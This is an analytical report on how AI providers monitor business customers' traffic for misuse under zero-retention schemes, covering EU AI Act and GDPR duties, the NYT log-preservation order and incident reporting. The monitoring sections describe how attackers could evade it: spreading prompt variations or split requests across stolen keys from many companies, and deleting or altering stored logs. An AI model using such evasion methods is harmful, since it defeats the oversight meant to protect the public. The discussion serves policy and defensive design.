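A provider that gets only a label will sometimes act on a false alarm. Suppose 1,000 honest companies use PSP, and each has a 1% chance of setting off a severe false alert in a given month. OpenAI would get about ten false alerts a month. If one other company was planning attacks, its alert would look like the rest. Suspending every company with an alert would cut off about ten innocent ones, while waiting for more alerts would give the attacker time.

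OpenAI says customers can appeal and choose to share relevant information. For a security firm that tests its clients' systems with permission, a copy of the contract might be enough. But a law firm may be unable to share the conversation, because the duty of confidentiality that made it choose zero retention still applies. Customers also choose which evidence to send, so a dishonest company could send only the harmless parts of a conversation, and OpenAI would have no copy to compare them with.

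False alarms are less disruptive under EFS because the customer's reviewer can open the conversation, see that the work was legitimate and close the case without interrupting the service. But these reviews take staff time. If a firm got 20 alerts a week and each took an hour, the reviewer would spend half the working week on them. Gogia says that zero retention in general moves the work of investigation to the customer but doesn't remove it.

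Also, fewer people would learn from the mistakes. Anthropic found its Dungeons & Dragons false alarms by analysing the conversations themselves. It can't do that with text its staff never see, and it has promised not to train its classifiers on data from EFS. Unless customers report their false alarms, Anthropic may not know that a rule is faulty.

### A campaign spread over several customers

Keeping each customer's data separate makes it harder to find an attacker who uses several customers' accounts. The attacker described earlier, who sends 300 variations of a forbidden prompt, could use keys stolen from 100 companies and send three variations through each. The chance that at least one succeeds would still be about 95%, but no company's records would contain more than three. Few attackers have 100 stolen keys, but someone who divides a harmful project into five innocent-looking questions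 needs only five keys to send each question through a different company's account.

A provider that held all the data could search for similar prompts across its customers, subject to its contracts. EFS can still search across one organisation's accounts, but Anthropic hasn't described how it would link the records of two organisations that each hold their own keys. OpenAI lists coordination across accounts among the risks that PSP should address, but doesn't specify whether those accounts can belong to different customers.

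With PSP, OpenAI could at least notice that five companies had set off the same kind of alert on the same day, but only if each part of the attack was suspicious enough to cause an alert. The cloud arrangements divide the evidence further, since AWS operates the safeguards on Bedrock and Google operates those on its own service. If an attacker used stolen accounts on both clouds, each company would see only part of the attack.

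One possible remedy is for the program to send the provider a coded fingerprint of each suspicious prompt, so that the provider can look for matches. A simple hash would match only identical text, so an attacker could defeat it by changing a word. An embedding like those Clio uses would match rewordings, but it would also reveal roughly what the prompt was about. The provider would hold something much closer to the content the customer wanted to keep to itself.

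### Deleted or altered logs

Because the customer controls its storage, it can also delete what is there. An abuser might erase a conversation, or replace it with something harmless, before the program has read it together with later ones. A thief who has broken into the customer's cloud account, not just stolen a key to the model, could do the same. Logs can also disappear by accident, for example if an administrator sets the storage to delete files after seven days.

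The provider can't restore the missing text because it kept no copy, but it could detect the loss. Before sending each record to the customer, the provider could hash the text and keep only the hash. If the stored record later gave a different hash, someone would have changed it, and if a hash had no matching record, someone would have deleted it. The provider could then block further requests until the customer explained the gap. Cloud companies also sell storage that prevents anyone from deleting a file before a set date.

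Neither company's announcement describes such checks, though OpenAI imposes technical and operational requirements on customers who store the data themselves, and these may cover deletion. The customer's encryption keys pose a similar problem, because a customer can make every stored record unreadable by withdrawing the program's permission to use them. This power protects customers, but it also lets a dishonest customer end the monitoring at any time.

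### Trusting the provider's program

To search encrypted conversations, the program has to decrypt them. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* therefore distinguishes a promise that a company's employees can't see the data from a promise that its systems can't. Both companies promise only that their employees can't. The customer has to trust that the company accurately describes what the program looks for and everything it sends out, and that the description will still be accurate after the next update.

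A short alert is easier to trust than a long one because it can reveal less. If OpenAI used ten categories and four levels of severity, an alert could take 40 different values, which is about five bits of information. A single letter of ordinary computer text takes eight bits, so the alert could not contain a prompt. The customer would still need some way to confirm that the program sends nothing else.

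In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Sai Deep Tetali, who leads an OpenAI team that builds privacy infrastructure, discusses two hardware techniques that can help with that. Confidential computing runs a program in a sealed part of a processor, so that even the machine's operator can't look inside. Remote attestation lets the processor prove which program it is running. A customer could use both to release its decryption key only to a version of the program that it, or an auditor it trusts, had approved.

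This would prove which program was running, but not that it was any good. Judging that requires inspecting the code, but publishing the detection rules would help attackers avoid them. An independent auditor could inspect the code in private. As of early September, neither company had published an independent audit of its design or the criteria its program uses to identify an attack.

Tetali also lists updates among the open problems. The provider can't respond quickly to a new attack if the customer has to approve each new version, but approval protects the customer much less if it is automatic. Tetali calls the whole subject an open area of exploration, so the talk isn't evidence that PSP already has these protections. Gogia thinks PSP is entirely feasible and that the hard part is verifying it.

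### How well the systems detect misuse

Neither company's announcement nor OpenAI's documentation of its data controls gives a detection rate or a false alarm rate. Published results for safety classifiers don't supply these rates, because they mostly measure single exchanges. Anthropic's claim that it caught several attacks only by looking across requests supports keeping records for a time. But Anthropic held those records itself and its staff could investigate them, so the claim doesn't show how many attacks a program would catch without their help.

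A useful test would run the same staged attacks under three conditions: checks on single requests, 30 days of logs held by the provider, and logs held by the customer. Comparing the last two would show what the provider loses when it cannot read the text or combine it with other customers' records. With the provider's permission, a large customer could run part of this test by staging an attack on its own account and checking whether an alert arrives. It could not stage an attack across other companies' accounts, where these systems are probably weakest.

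## What the law requires and what it restricts

In the EU, providers of highly capable general-purpose models must track serious harm that their models contribute to after release, but data protection law limits what they may collect and keep for that purpose. Neither set of rules specifies how much of a customer's traffic a provider must monitor, so much depends on how companies, regulators and courts interpret a few short clauses.

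### The duty in Article 55

Article 55 of the EU AI Act applies to general-purpose models with systemic risk. This is a risk that comes from a model's most advanced capabilities and can spread through the many products built on it, such as a risk to public health or security. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its developer used more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train it. As artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* sets out, the provider of such a model must:

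- evaluate the model, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce systemic risks, including those that come from the model's use
- keep track of serious incidents, document them and report them to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models
- protect the model and its hardware against attack.

Article 55 doesn't mention logs or use the term "post-market monitoring". But a provider can hardly assess the risks of a model's use without knowing something about how it is used. Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, argues that the duty implies that providers collect their own telemetry. That probably goes too far, because a provider can also learn about incidents from hospitals, news reports or its own users, and the article doesn't specify which source to use.

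The Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI *system* that directly or indirectly leads to any of several harms, including death, serious harm to someone's health, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. A model provider therefore has to report events that happen inside products other companies run. In the case of the clinic's missing penicillin allergy, a mild rash would probably not count as serious harm, but a life-threatening allergic reaction would.

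These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the AI Office has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Office can demand documents, get access to a model to evaluate it, and order the provider to reduce a risk. It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For models already on the market when the duties began, enforcement starts in 2027, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra came out in 2026, so the later date doesn't apply to them.

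### Eleven methods of monitoring

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, a separate document from July 2025, gives details of how to monitor. Independent experts drafted its Safety and Security chapter at the Commission's request, and they call the Code a voluntary tool in their statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu. A provider that doesn't follow the Code must show the Commission another adequate way of complying with Article 55.

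Measure 3.5 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, in the chapter by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, covers post-market monitoring. The provider gathers information to decide whether a systemic risk has become unacceptable and whether it needs to update its Model Report, the safety file it gives the AI Office. It also uses its "best efforts" to gather information for forecasting when its models will reach a higher level of risk.

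The measure lists eleven example methods. Most of them don't require the provider to see customers' prompts:

| Method | Does the provider need prompts or answers? |
|---|---|
| Collecting feedback from end users | No, unless a user attaches a conversation |
| Reporting channels, which may be anonymous | No |
| Forms for reporting incidents | No |
| Bug bounties, which pay people who find faults | No |
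| Community evaluations and public leaderboards | No |
| Frequent discussions with affected groups | No |
| Searching software repositories, known malware, forums and social media for patterns of use | No |
| Supporting outside research on the model | Depends on the study |
| Privacy-preserving logging and analysis of metadata | Yes, at least during processing |
| Collecting information about breaches of the rules of use, and incidents that follow | Often |
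| Monitoring what outsiders can't see, such as a model's hidden reasoning | Yes |

A provider that signs the Code promises to take these methods into account but not to use each one, so it can decide against logging without breaking the Code. But its monitoring as a whole must be "appropriate", which the Code's glossary defines as suitable and necessary for the purpose.

A provider whose model has strong hacking abilities would have trouble meeting that standard with feedback forms and bug bounties alone, because attackers don't report their own misuse. It could still meet the standard without keeping prompts if its classifiers check requests as they arrive and it has some other way to find attacks spread over many requests. For a model that poses little risk of this kind, the first seven methods in the table may well be enough. Under the Code, effort should also be in proportion to the risk,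 so the AI Office could reasonably expect different monitoring from two providers that signed it.

Some requirements in Measure 3.5 are firmer. The provider must gather information about the model's capabilities, tendencies and effects. It must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable released version, including any reasoning the model writes before it answers, and to the version with the fewest safeguards. The provider can withhold this access only if the model is about as safe as one that already meets the Code's conditions for a safe model. The evaluators can find dangerous abilities that the provider missed, but they test the model themselves and don't see how customers use it.

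### Models and systems

One of the chapter's opening recitals states that it applies to models and not to AI systems. Under the same recital, providers should consider the software and computing resources that people will foreseeably combine with the model, since these affect how dangerous it is. The European Commission's *General FAQ* states that a model provider's obligations continue after the model becomes part of a system.

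Measure 3.5 expressly requires a provider to monitor its model as part of a system only if the provider itself offers or uses that system. OpenAI therefore has to monitor its models inside ChatGPT. The software firm's document assistant is someone else's system, so the provider must consider how its model behaves in such products but has no express duty to monitor the assistant itself. Elsewhere in the Code, a provider is expected to describe how its model fits into AI systems only "insofar as the Signatory is aware" of it.

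This limit is sensible for a provider that cannot see into its customers' products, but it also gives the provider little incentive to find out more. A system-level signal, such as a jump in the share of summaries that omit something important, may reveal a risk, but the Code does not clearly require anyone to send it to the provider.

Article 72 explicitly requires post-market monitoring, but only for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The company that puts the system on the market is responsible, which here means the software firm rather than the model's developer. If the firm sold a version of its assistant for ranking CVs, it would have to collect and analyse data on how well that version works for as long as it was in use. According to the European Commission's *Article 72*, these data "may be provided by deployers" or come from other sources. The requirement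 excludes sensitive operational data from police customers.

The ordinary document assistant is probably not high-risk, even when a clinic uses it to summarise letters, though that could change if the firm marketed it for a medical purpose. Article 72 would most likely impose no duties on anyone for the penicillin mistake as described.

The requirement to have a monitoring plan doesn't apply to anyone yet. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* confirms that an amendment to the Act in July 2026, part of the Digital Omnibus, postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products such as medical devices. The original wording, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 72 AI Act*, required the Commission to adopt a binding template for monitoring plans by February 2026. The amendment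 instead requires it to publish guidance with a template by 2 September 2027, only three months before the first companies need a plan.

Which regulator supervises a system also depends on this distinction. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the AI Office enforces the rules on transparency and banned practices for systems whose provider also developed the model, and national authorities handle most other systems. The AI Office could therefore examine both ChatGPT and the model behind it. For the document assistant, the AI Office would examine the model and a national authority would examine the product.

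### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, cover large developers of the most capable models. Both require developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report certain safety incidents to the state. Neither contains an equivalent of Measure 3.5 or requires developers to keep their customers' prompts.

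SB 53 can make monitoring compulsory indirectly. A developer's published framework must describe how the developer identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, and California can fine a developer that doesn't follow its framework. A developer that promises in its framework to analyse traffic for attacks must therefore do so, which gives cautious developers a reason to promise less.

### What data protection law allows

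Monitoring is still subject to data protection law under the AI Act. Under the current Article 2(7), reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), EU law on personal data, privacy and confidential communications applies to personal data that companies process under the Act. Apart from two articles with special rules, the Act leaves the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, unchanged.

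Under the GDPR, a company needs a legal ground to process personal data. A provider could rely on its legal duty to report a serious incident when it writes the report. That duty is a weak ground for storing every prompt in case an incident happens, since Article 55 of the AI Act doesn't require providers to do so. The more likely ground for storing prompts is the provider's "legitimate interests".

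To rely on legitimate interests as its legal basis under the GDPR, a provider must have a lawful interest, need the data to pursue it, and check that the interests and rights of the people concerned don't outweigh it. *Opinion 28/2024* on AI models, from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, gives improving threat detection in an information system as an example of an interest that may qualify. The EU's Court of Justice had accepted a similar interest in *Breyer* (2016), a case about website operators that kept visitors' internet addresses to defend against attacks. A provider therefore has a good argument for some monitoring, but it must still show why it needs the particular data it keeps.

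Three further principles affect a log of prompts:

- **Purpose limitation:** the provider must state why it collects the data and may not reuse them for an incompatible purpose. If it keeps prompts to catch hackers, it can't simply use them later to study which professions are adopting AI.
- **Data minimisation:** it may keep only what it needs. A classifier score is enough to count flags, but a provider that wants to find 300 variations of one forbidden prompt needs the text or something close to it.
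- **Storage limitation:** it must delete or anonymise the data once it no longer needs them. Thirty days is easier to defend for finding an attack that lasts three weeks than for finding a single bad request, which a classifier can catch at once.

Hale reported that content flagged under Anthropic's 30-day rule can be stored for up to two years. Storing it that long is harder to justify when the flag was false, as most flags on ordinary traffic are. A provider could reduce the problem by running a second, more accurate classifier before deciding to keep anything longer, without having a person read the conversations.

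### Processor or controller

In most business contracts, the customer is the controller of the personal data in its prompts and the provider is its processor. With the document assistant, the clinic is the controller of its patients' letters. The software firm is the clinic's processor, and the provider works for the firm as a further processor. A processor may use the data only on the controller's documented instructions. If it decides for itself the purposes and means of processing, it counts as a controller for that processing under Article 28(10) of the GDPR.

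A provider can argue that it stays a processor when it searches prompts for misuse. The GDPR requires processors to keep data secure, and the clinic benefits if the provider notices that a thief is using the software firm's key. The contract can also list abuse monitoring among the customer's instructions.

The argument is weaker when the provider looks for wrongdoing by the customer or its users. The clinic has no need to have its letters searched for weapons research. The provider decides which uses to look for, sets the threshold for a flag and can cut off the customer. In *Guidelines 07/2020*, the European Data Protection Board leaves certain decisions to the controller, including which data to process, for how long, and who may have access. Anthropic decided how long to keep data when it introduced its 30-day rule, even for businesses that had negotiated zero retention. (A customer does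 make a choice when it accepts a provider's standard terms, so this alone doesn't settle the matter.)

Under the same guidelines, an organisation is normally the controller when a law gives it a task that involves processing data. Article 55 of the AI Act gives the task of tracking incidents to the provider, not to its customers. A provider is therefore probably a controller when it analyses business prompts to protect the public or to meet its own duties under the Act. It may remain a processor when it only protects a customer's account from thieves. Since one log can serve both purposes, a provider could have both roles for the same log.

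As a controller, the provider would need its own legal ground. It would also have to inform the people whose data it holds, including patients who have never heard of it, unless that would take disproportionate effort. The GDPR sets a stricter test for health data, which is probably the most serious legal obstacle to retention for European hospitals. Legitimate interests alone are not enough. A clinic can use the exception for medical care, but that exception doesn't obviously cover an AI company looking for hackers. A provider could cite a substantial public interest, but that exception needs a basis in EU or national law, and Article 55 of the AI Act has no specific provision on health data.

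Customers also take a risk if they sign vague terms. In March 2024 the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees EU institutions, found that the European Commission's contract for Microsoft 365 did not specify clearly enough which personal data Microsoft would collect and why. The Supervisor ordered the Commission to fix this, and in July 2025 found that it had. The case concerned office software and a parallel law for EU institutions, but the regulator held the customer responsible. A hospital could also be held responsible for an unclear clause on "safety monitoring" in its contract with a provider.

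OpenAI's and Anthropic's new systems leave the logs with the customer, which reduces the data a provider holds but may not change its legal role. In *Wirtschaftsakademie* (2018), the Court of Justice ruled that an organisation with a Facebook page was a joint controller with Facebook, although it received only anonymous statistics about visitors. By the same reasoning, a provider that decides what its program searches for in a customer's storage could share responsibility for the search, even if its staff can't read anything stored there.

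### When a trigger rate is personal data

Under the GDPR, personal data is any information about a person who can be identified, directly or indirectly. A trigger rate for a whole service doesn't meet this definition. A rate for a company with 5,000 employees usually doesn't either, because the GDPR protects people, not companies. A rate for a doctor who practises alone is probably personal data, and so is a clinic's rate for a Sunday when only one doctor is working, at least if the manager who sees it knows the rota.

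Rates for individual user codes are harder to classify. The software firm can link each code to a person, so for the firm these rates are personal data. For the provider, it depends on whether it could realistically identify the users. In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), an EU body had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of a failed bank, replaced their names with codes and sent the comments to the consulting firm Deloitte. The Court of Justice ruled that coded data may be personal for the body that has the key but not for a recipient that has no reasonable way to identify anyone. The EU body still had to inform the people who commented about the recipients of their comments, because it could identify those people itself.

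If the firm creates its codes by plainly hashing each user's email address, a provider that also has millions of consumer accounts could hash its own list of addresses and look for matches. With a random code that only the firm can trace, the provider has a much better argument that the rate isn't personal data in its hands. But *Breyer* weakens that argument if the provider can lawfully get the name from someone else. A contract that requires the firm to identify abusive users on request might be enough.

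If a rate describes an identifiable person, the category can make it more sensitive. In *OT* (2022), a case about officials' declarations of interests, the Court of Justice held that data count as sensitive if they indirectly reveal someone's sexual orientation. On that reasoning, a series of self-harm flags on one employee's account would probably be health data, even if the flags were false, because the court ruled in *Meta Platforms* (2023) that the protection doesn't depend on whether the information is correct. By contrast, a flag on a doctor's request about a patient's drug use reveals little about the doctor's own health.

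A provider can still keep exact rates by user, but it has to treat them as personal data, with a stated purpose, a time limit and restricted access. Calling the rates "metadata" or "telemetry" in a contract doesn't change this.

### Confidential messages and professional secrets

The EU's ePrivacy Directive forbids anyone other than the users from intercepting or storing their communications over public networks without consent, with some legal exceptions. A conversation between a person and a model probably falls outside the strictest part of this rule, because the law is mainly about messages between people. But if the model summarises email or joins a group chat, the provider could be handling other people's protected messages. Another rule in the directive covers software that reads information from a user's device. A coding agent that sends telemetry from a developer's laptop generally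 needs the user's consent, unless it needs the information to provide the service the user asked for.

Some professions have stricter rules. In Germany, a doctor or lawyer who reveals a client's secret can commit a crime under section 203 of the Criminal Code. They may share secrets with a service provider as far as its work requires, but they must bind it to secrecy, and it must bind its own subcontractors. A German clinic could use the document assistant on these terms. It is much less clear that the clinic could let the model's provider keep the letters for another 30 days to look for misuse by strangers, since the clinic doesn't need that to get its summary.

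HIPAA, the American health privacy law, is somewhat less restrictive for providers. A company that handles patient data for a hospital must sign a contract that limits what it can do with the data. The contract may allow the company to use the data for its own management and legal responsibilities. Monitoring for stolen access keys fits those purposes fairly well, but research on how doctors use AI does not.

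Ordinary contracts can be the strictest limit on what a provider stores. A bank may have promised a client that no third party will store the client's documents, and the GDPR's exceptions don't release the bank from that promise. If the provider agrees to zero data retention, the bank can use its model without asking every client for permission.

### An incident report without the prompt

The duty to report and the promise to retain no data conflict most directly after a serious incident. Suppose the patient had nearly died and the clinic told the provider six weeks later. Under the Code, the provider's report should include a root cause analysis describing the model's outputs and the inputs that led to them. By then the provider would have neither the letter nor the summary, whether the firm had zero data retention or a standard 30-day log.

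Any metadata the provider still had wouldn't fill the gap. The provider could try to reproduce the mistake with an invented letter, but a successful test would prove little unless the provider knew which parts of the real letter the assistant had sent.

The Code seems to anticipate such conflicts, because it has providers report the information "redacted to the extent necessary to comply with other Union law". If the provider had kept the letter, it could remove the patient's name, date of birth and address, and still report that the model left out an allergy from a letter about a hospital stay. The AI Office doesn't need to know who the patient is to understand the mistake.

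The clause doesn't help with text that the provider doesn't have. It also covers only EU law, not contractual promises to customers or American health privacy rules. Germany's section 203 is national law, so a provider couldn't rely on the clause for that rule alone, though the GDPR would often protect the same information. The Act protects business secrets separately by requiring the AI Office to treat what it receives as confidential.

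Two other phrases in the Code are more useful under zero retention. Providers report to "the best of their knowledge" and record any information they "do not yet have" as missing, so a provider could honestly submit an incomplete report. But "yet" implies that the missing information will arrive later. After deletion, the provider can get it only if the software firm or the clinic has a copy and may lawfully share it.

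One of the Code's recitals counts against the provider here. Samwald and colleagues warn that a provider can't track the relevant information only in retrospect, because it may already be lost or overwritten. On this basis, the AI Office could object to a provider that offers zero retention on its strongest models and has no plan for getting evidence after an incident. It would be harder for the Office to object to zero retention in general, because logging is only one of the eleven example methods and data minimisation is itself a legal duty.

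A provider could prepare by contractually requiring its business customers to keep the records and supply a redacted copy after a serious incident. The Code encourages such agreements with downstream companies. The software firm would then need similar terms with its 400 customers, and some of them would refuse.

The Code also asks providers to keep incident documentation for at least five years, subject to other EU law. This applies only to the incident file, so it doesn't conflict with deleting ordinary logs after 30 days. A provider should still leave the patient's full letter out of that file if a description is enough.

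### When a court wants the logs

Others can also ask for data that a provider stores for safety. *The New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement in late 2023, and other publishers later brought similar claims. The publishers wanted ChatGPT's logs to find out how often it reproduced their articles. In January 2025 the magistrate judge, Ona Wang, declined to make OpenAI preserve everything, but asked whether it could set aside or anonymise chats that users had asked it to delete. OpenAI replied that users' wishes and many privacy laws prevented this.

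On 13 May 2025, Wang (2025), in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, ordered OpenAI to keep all output logs it would otherwise have deleted, even where a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law might require it. The next day OpenAI (2025) asked her to reconsider, arguing that the order forced it to disregard legal and contractual commitments to hundreds of millions of people, businesses and governments. She refused, and so did the district judge, Sidney Stein. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that Stein considered it a "permissible inference" that some users delete chats because they have used the model to infringe copyright.

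The order's effect on a customer depended on the customer's retention terms. According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), it covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT and ordinary API customers, but not the Enterprise and Edu versions. API customers with zero data retention were unaffected because OpenAI had no data of theirs to preserve. If the software firm had used the ordinary API that summer, the clinic's letters would have stayed on OpenAI's systems long after the 30 days the firm expected.

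OpenAI's duty to preserve new data ended on 26 September 2025, after about four and a half months. Under the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), it still had to keep the data it had already set aside, except data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. It also had to continue preserving logs from accounts linked to websites that the publishers had named. During those four and a half months, the earlier preservation order had kept European users' deleted chats in storage.

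OpenAI said that the publishers had no access to the preserved logs, but the court ordered it to hand over a separate sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) describes these as a random sample from December 2022 to November 2024, with none from business or API customers. National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) reports that Stein upheld the order on 5 January 2026. MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026) quotes his finding that Wang had "adequately balanced" users' privacy against the relevance of the logs.

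Data that a provider prepares for its own analysis can also become evidence. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *News outlets ask judge to sanction OpenAI in copyright case* that in July 2026 the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI for allegedly hiding and destroying evidence. According to Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT*, they allege that OpenAI told the court that collecting and anonymising logs would be a heavy burden when it already had a database of about 78 million anonymised conversations, which it had used internally to look for copyright infringement. These are one side's claims in a lawsuit, but if they are right, a provider that builds a privacy-protecting collection for its own research will find it harder to argue that it can't produce one for a court.

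The case is strong evidence that data can be kept past its promised deletion date, though it doesn't show that this happens often. It also shows a risk of the 2026 retention rules, since a court could order Anthropic to stop deleting the prompts it stores under its 30-day rule.

When customers hold the logs, they take on much of this risk, but the provider may still face some of it. Someone who sues the provider could still try to get the logs, because American courts can require a party to produce documents under its "control", even if another company stores them. If the provider's program is only allowed to search the logs for misuse, the provider could answer that it has no right to copy them. That answer would be less convincing if the contract let the provider demand the records after an incident, but such a term would help the provider fill the gap in its report to the AI Office.

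## How reports from deployers and users reach the provider

A provider that has deleted the text of a request, or never had it, may still learn of a harm from a report. Someone has to notice the harm, link it to the model, find a way to report it and send evidence. The provider then has to sort the report, reproduce the fault, act on it and reply. Reports can get lost at any of these steps, often before they reach the provider.

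### Noticing a harm and finding a channel

Suppose the assistant's summary of a referral letter omits a penicillin allergy, and a patient of the clinic takes penicillin and develops a rash. The doctor may treat the rash without discovering the mistake, because discovering it would require opening the original letter and comparing it with the summary. Staff use the assistant so that they don't have to read the whole letter, so they probably discover few mistakes this way. An omission that does no harm will almost certainly go unnoticed.

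Even a doctor who compares a summary with the original and finds a mistake may not think of the model. The clinic bought a document assistant and may not know which company's model it uses, so the doctor would probably complain to the software firm's help desk. An employee there might advise the doctor to check summaries against the original, then close the ticket without telling the model's provider.

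People notice faults that automated systems miss. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. The study covered faults in running services, which engineers build monitors to catch. The share that only a person would notice is probably much higher for errors such as a fluent summary that leaves out a fact.

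*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) found that some model developers have no channel through which users or the public can report harm. Where forms exist, they don't always include a question about what harm occurred. By November 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that assesses AI companies' safety practices, had found no published framework for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta. Without one, a deployer such as a clinic may not know how to report an incident, though the company may have internal procedures. OpenAI told the institute that it had formal response plans, thresholds for escalating a problem and staff on call.

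Providers can miss most cases even if no single step works badly. If half of the remaining cases were lost at each of the four steps, from noticing the harm to sending the evidence, only one in 16 would reach the provider.

### Under-reporting in medicine

Researchers have measured this loss for medicines. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that estimated what share of side effects went unreported. The median estimate was 94%, and the middle half of the estimates ran from 82% to 98%. For serious side effects, the median was 80% in some studies of general practice and 95% in several hospital studies.

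Reporting was even worse for medical devices. In 1986 the US General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that hospitals reported fewer than 1% of device problems to the Food and Drug Administration. It also found that they were less likely to report more serious problems. In 1990 Congress required hospitals to report deaths and serious injuries from devices, in many cases to the manufacturer. The hospital corresponds to the clinic in this comparison, and the manufacturer to the software firm.

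These figures are old, and they don't transfer directly to AI. A button inside a product is easier to use than a paper form, but doctors learn during their training to report drugs' side effects, and few receptionists have learned to report a bad summary.

If the medicines figure did apply, each harmful omission would have a 6% chance of reaching the provider. Ten omissions across the firm's 400 customers would produce no report 54% of the time (0.94¹⁰). With 50 omissions, the chance of at least one report would be about 95%, but the provider could expect only three reports and might easily treat them as unrelated.

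The share of harms that people report can also change. If a news story about AI in clinics raised that share from 6% to 12%, the provider would get twice as many reports even if its model made the mistake just as often as before.

### What the clinic can lawfully send

The clinic's staff may hesitate to report because the best evidence is a patient's letter. Under the data protection and secrecy rules described earlier, they can still send quite a lot:

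| Evidence | To the software firm | To the model's provider |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the mistake, without patient details | Yes | Yes |
| Time, feature used and software version | Yes | Yes |
| Code that identifies the request | Yes | Normally through the firm, since the code may lead to the stored letter |
| Invented letter that produces the same mistake | Yes | Yes |
| Letter and summary with identifying details removed | Yes | Probably, if nobody could realistically work out who the patient is |
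| Original letter and summary | Yes, as far as the firm needs them to find the fault | Only if the contracts and the clinic's instructions cover it, or the patient explicitly agrees |

The firm can receive more than the provider can because it already handles the clinic's letters on the clinic's behalf, and that work includes finding faults in its own product. The provider may also want to use the letter for its own purposes, such as improving the model or reporting to an authority, which the clinic's instructions don't automatically cover.

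Even with the patient's name removed, a rare disease and the date of a hospital stay could identify someone in a small town. A feedback button may also attach the whole conversation, so the clinic should find out what the button sends before staff press it.

An invented letter avoids most of these problems. The clinic, or better the firm, could make one as follows:

1. Write a letter about a fictional patient, with the same length and layout as the real one and the allergy in the same place.
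2. Ask the assistant for a summary 20 times.
3. Count how many summaries leave out the allergy.
4. Check which parts of the letter the assistant sent to the model.

If the model leaves out the allergy one time in ten, 20 attempts have an 88% chance of showing the mistake at least once. The fourth step matters most to the provider. If the assistant never sent the part about the allergy, the firm has to fix its own software, and the provider can close the case. Otherwise, the provider gets a test that its engineers can run without seeing anything about a real patient.

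The test may still fail to reproduce the mistake, perhaps because the provider has since updated the model or because something unusual in the real letter caused it. The clinic should therefore keep the original letter and summary for as long as its rules allow.

### Sorting the reports

The clinic's report arrives among complaints about slow answers, wrong bills and refused requests, and is as easy to miss as the first complaints about Anthropic's bugs in 2025. A provider has to decide which reports its staff read first, and that choice affects what it learns.

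Cebrian, Gómez and Fernández Llorca (2025), in *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models*, simulated this choice for an organisation that receives more reports than it can handle. The reports come from ordinary users (the "community"), organised crowds of testers, and experts. Each has an accessibility a between 0 and 1, which measures how easily someone could run into the problem, and a potential damage d. Its priority is:

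priority = log(1 + a × d)

The table shows a typical report from each source, calculated from the values that Cebrian and colleagues chose. The calculation uses average accessibility and median damage, and the last column gives the median amount of work.

| Source | Reports a month | Accessibility | Damage | Priority | Work to handle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Community | 25 | 0.71 | 126 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
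| Organised testers | 12 | 0.50 | 283 | 5.0 | 7.4 |
| Experts | 5 | 0.29 | 794 | 5.4 | 20 |

A typical expert report gets higher priority than a typical user report, although people are much more likely to run into the problem the user reported. The expert report also takes more than four times as much work. On average, five expert reports a month take about as much work as all 25 user reports, so an organisation that handles the highest priorities first can run out of time before it gets to many of the user reports.

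Cebrian and colleagues simulated four policies for deciding which reports to handle first: first come, first served; random order; highest priority first; and a mixture of high priority and variety. The last two did more to reduce severe risks, especially those that experts found, but they could neglect widespread problems that ordinary users reported. In the simulation, handling some kinds of reports also encourages more of them and discourages other kinds, so the organisation could eventually mistake the reports it has encouraged for a picture of all the risks.

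The researchers tested the simulation on several real datasets, including more than a million ChatGPT conversations from WildChat. The result still depends on their assumption that experts find the most damaging problems. That assumption could fail in a clinic, for example, where a receptionist may be the first to see a problem that could kill a patient.

A provider could reduce the bias by keeping some of its reviewers' time for a random sample of low-priority reports. It could also group similar reports before ranking them. A single report of a missing allergy would probably rank low, but 12 such reports from different clinics should rank much higher.

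### What a provider can do about a report

If the provider still has a log of the request, the first thing to do is save it before automatic deletion. After that, the right response depends on the fault:

| Action | When it helps | For the missing allergy |
|---|---|---|
| Change a filter | The harmful request or answer is recognisable | Little use, since the summary looks normal |
| Suspend an account | A customer or user is abusing the model | Harmful, since all 400 businesses would lose the assistant |
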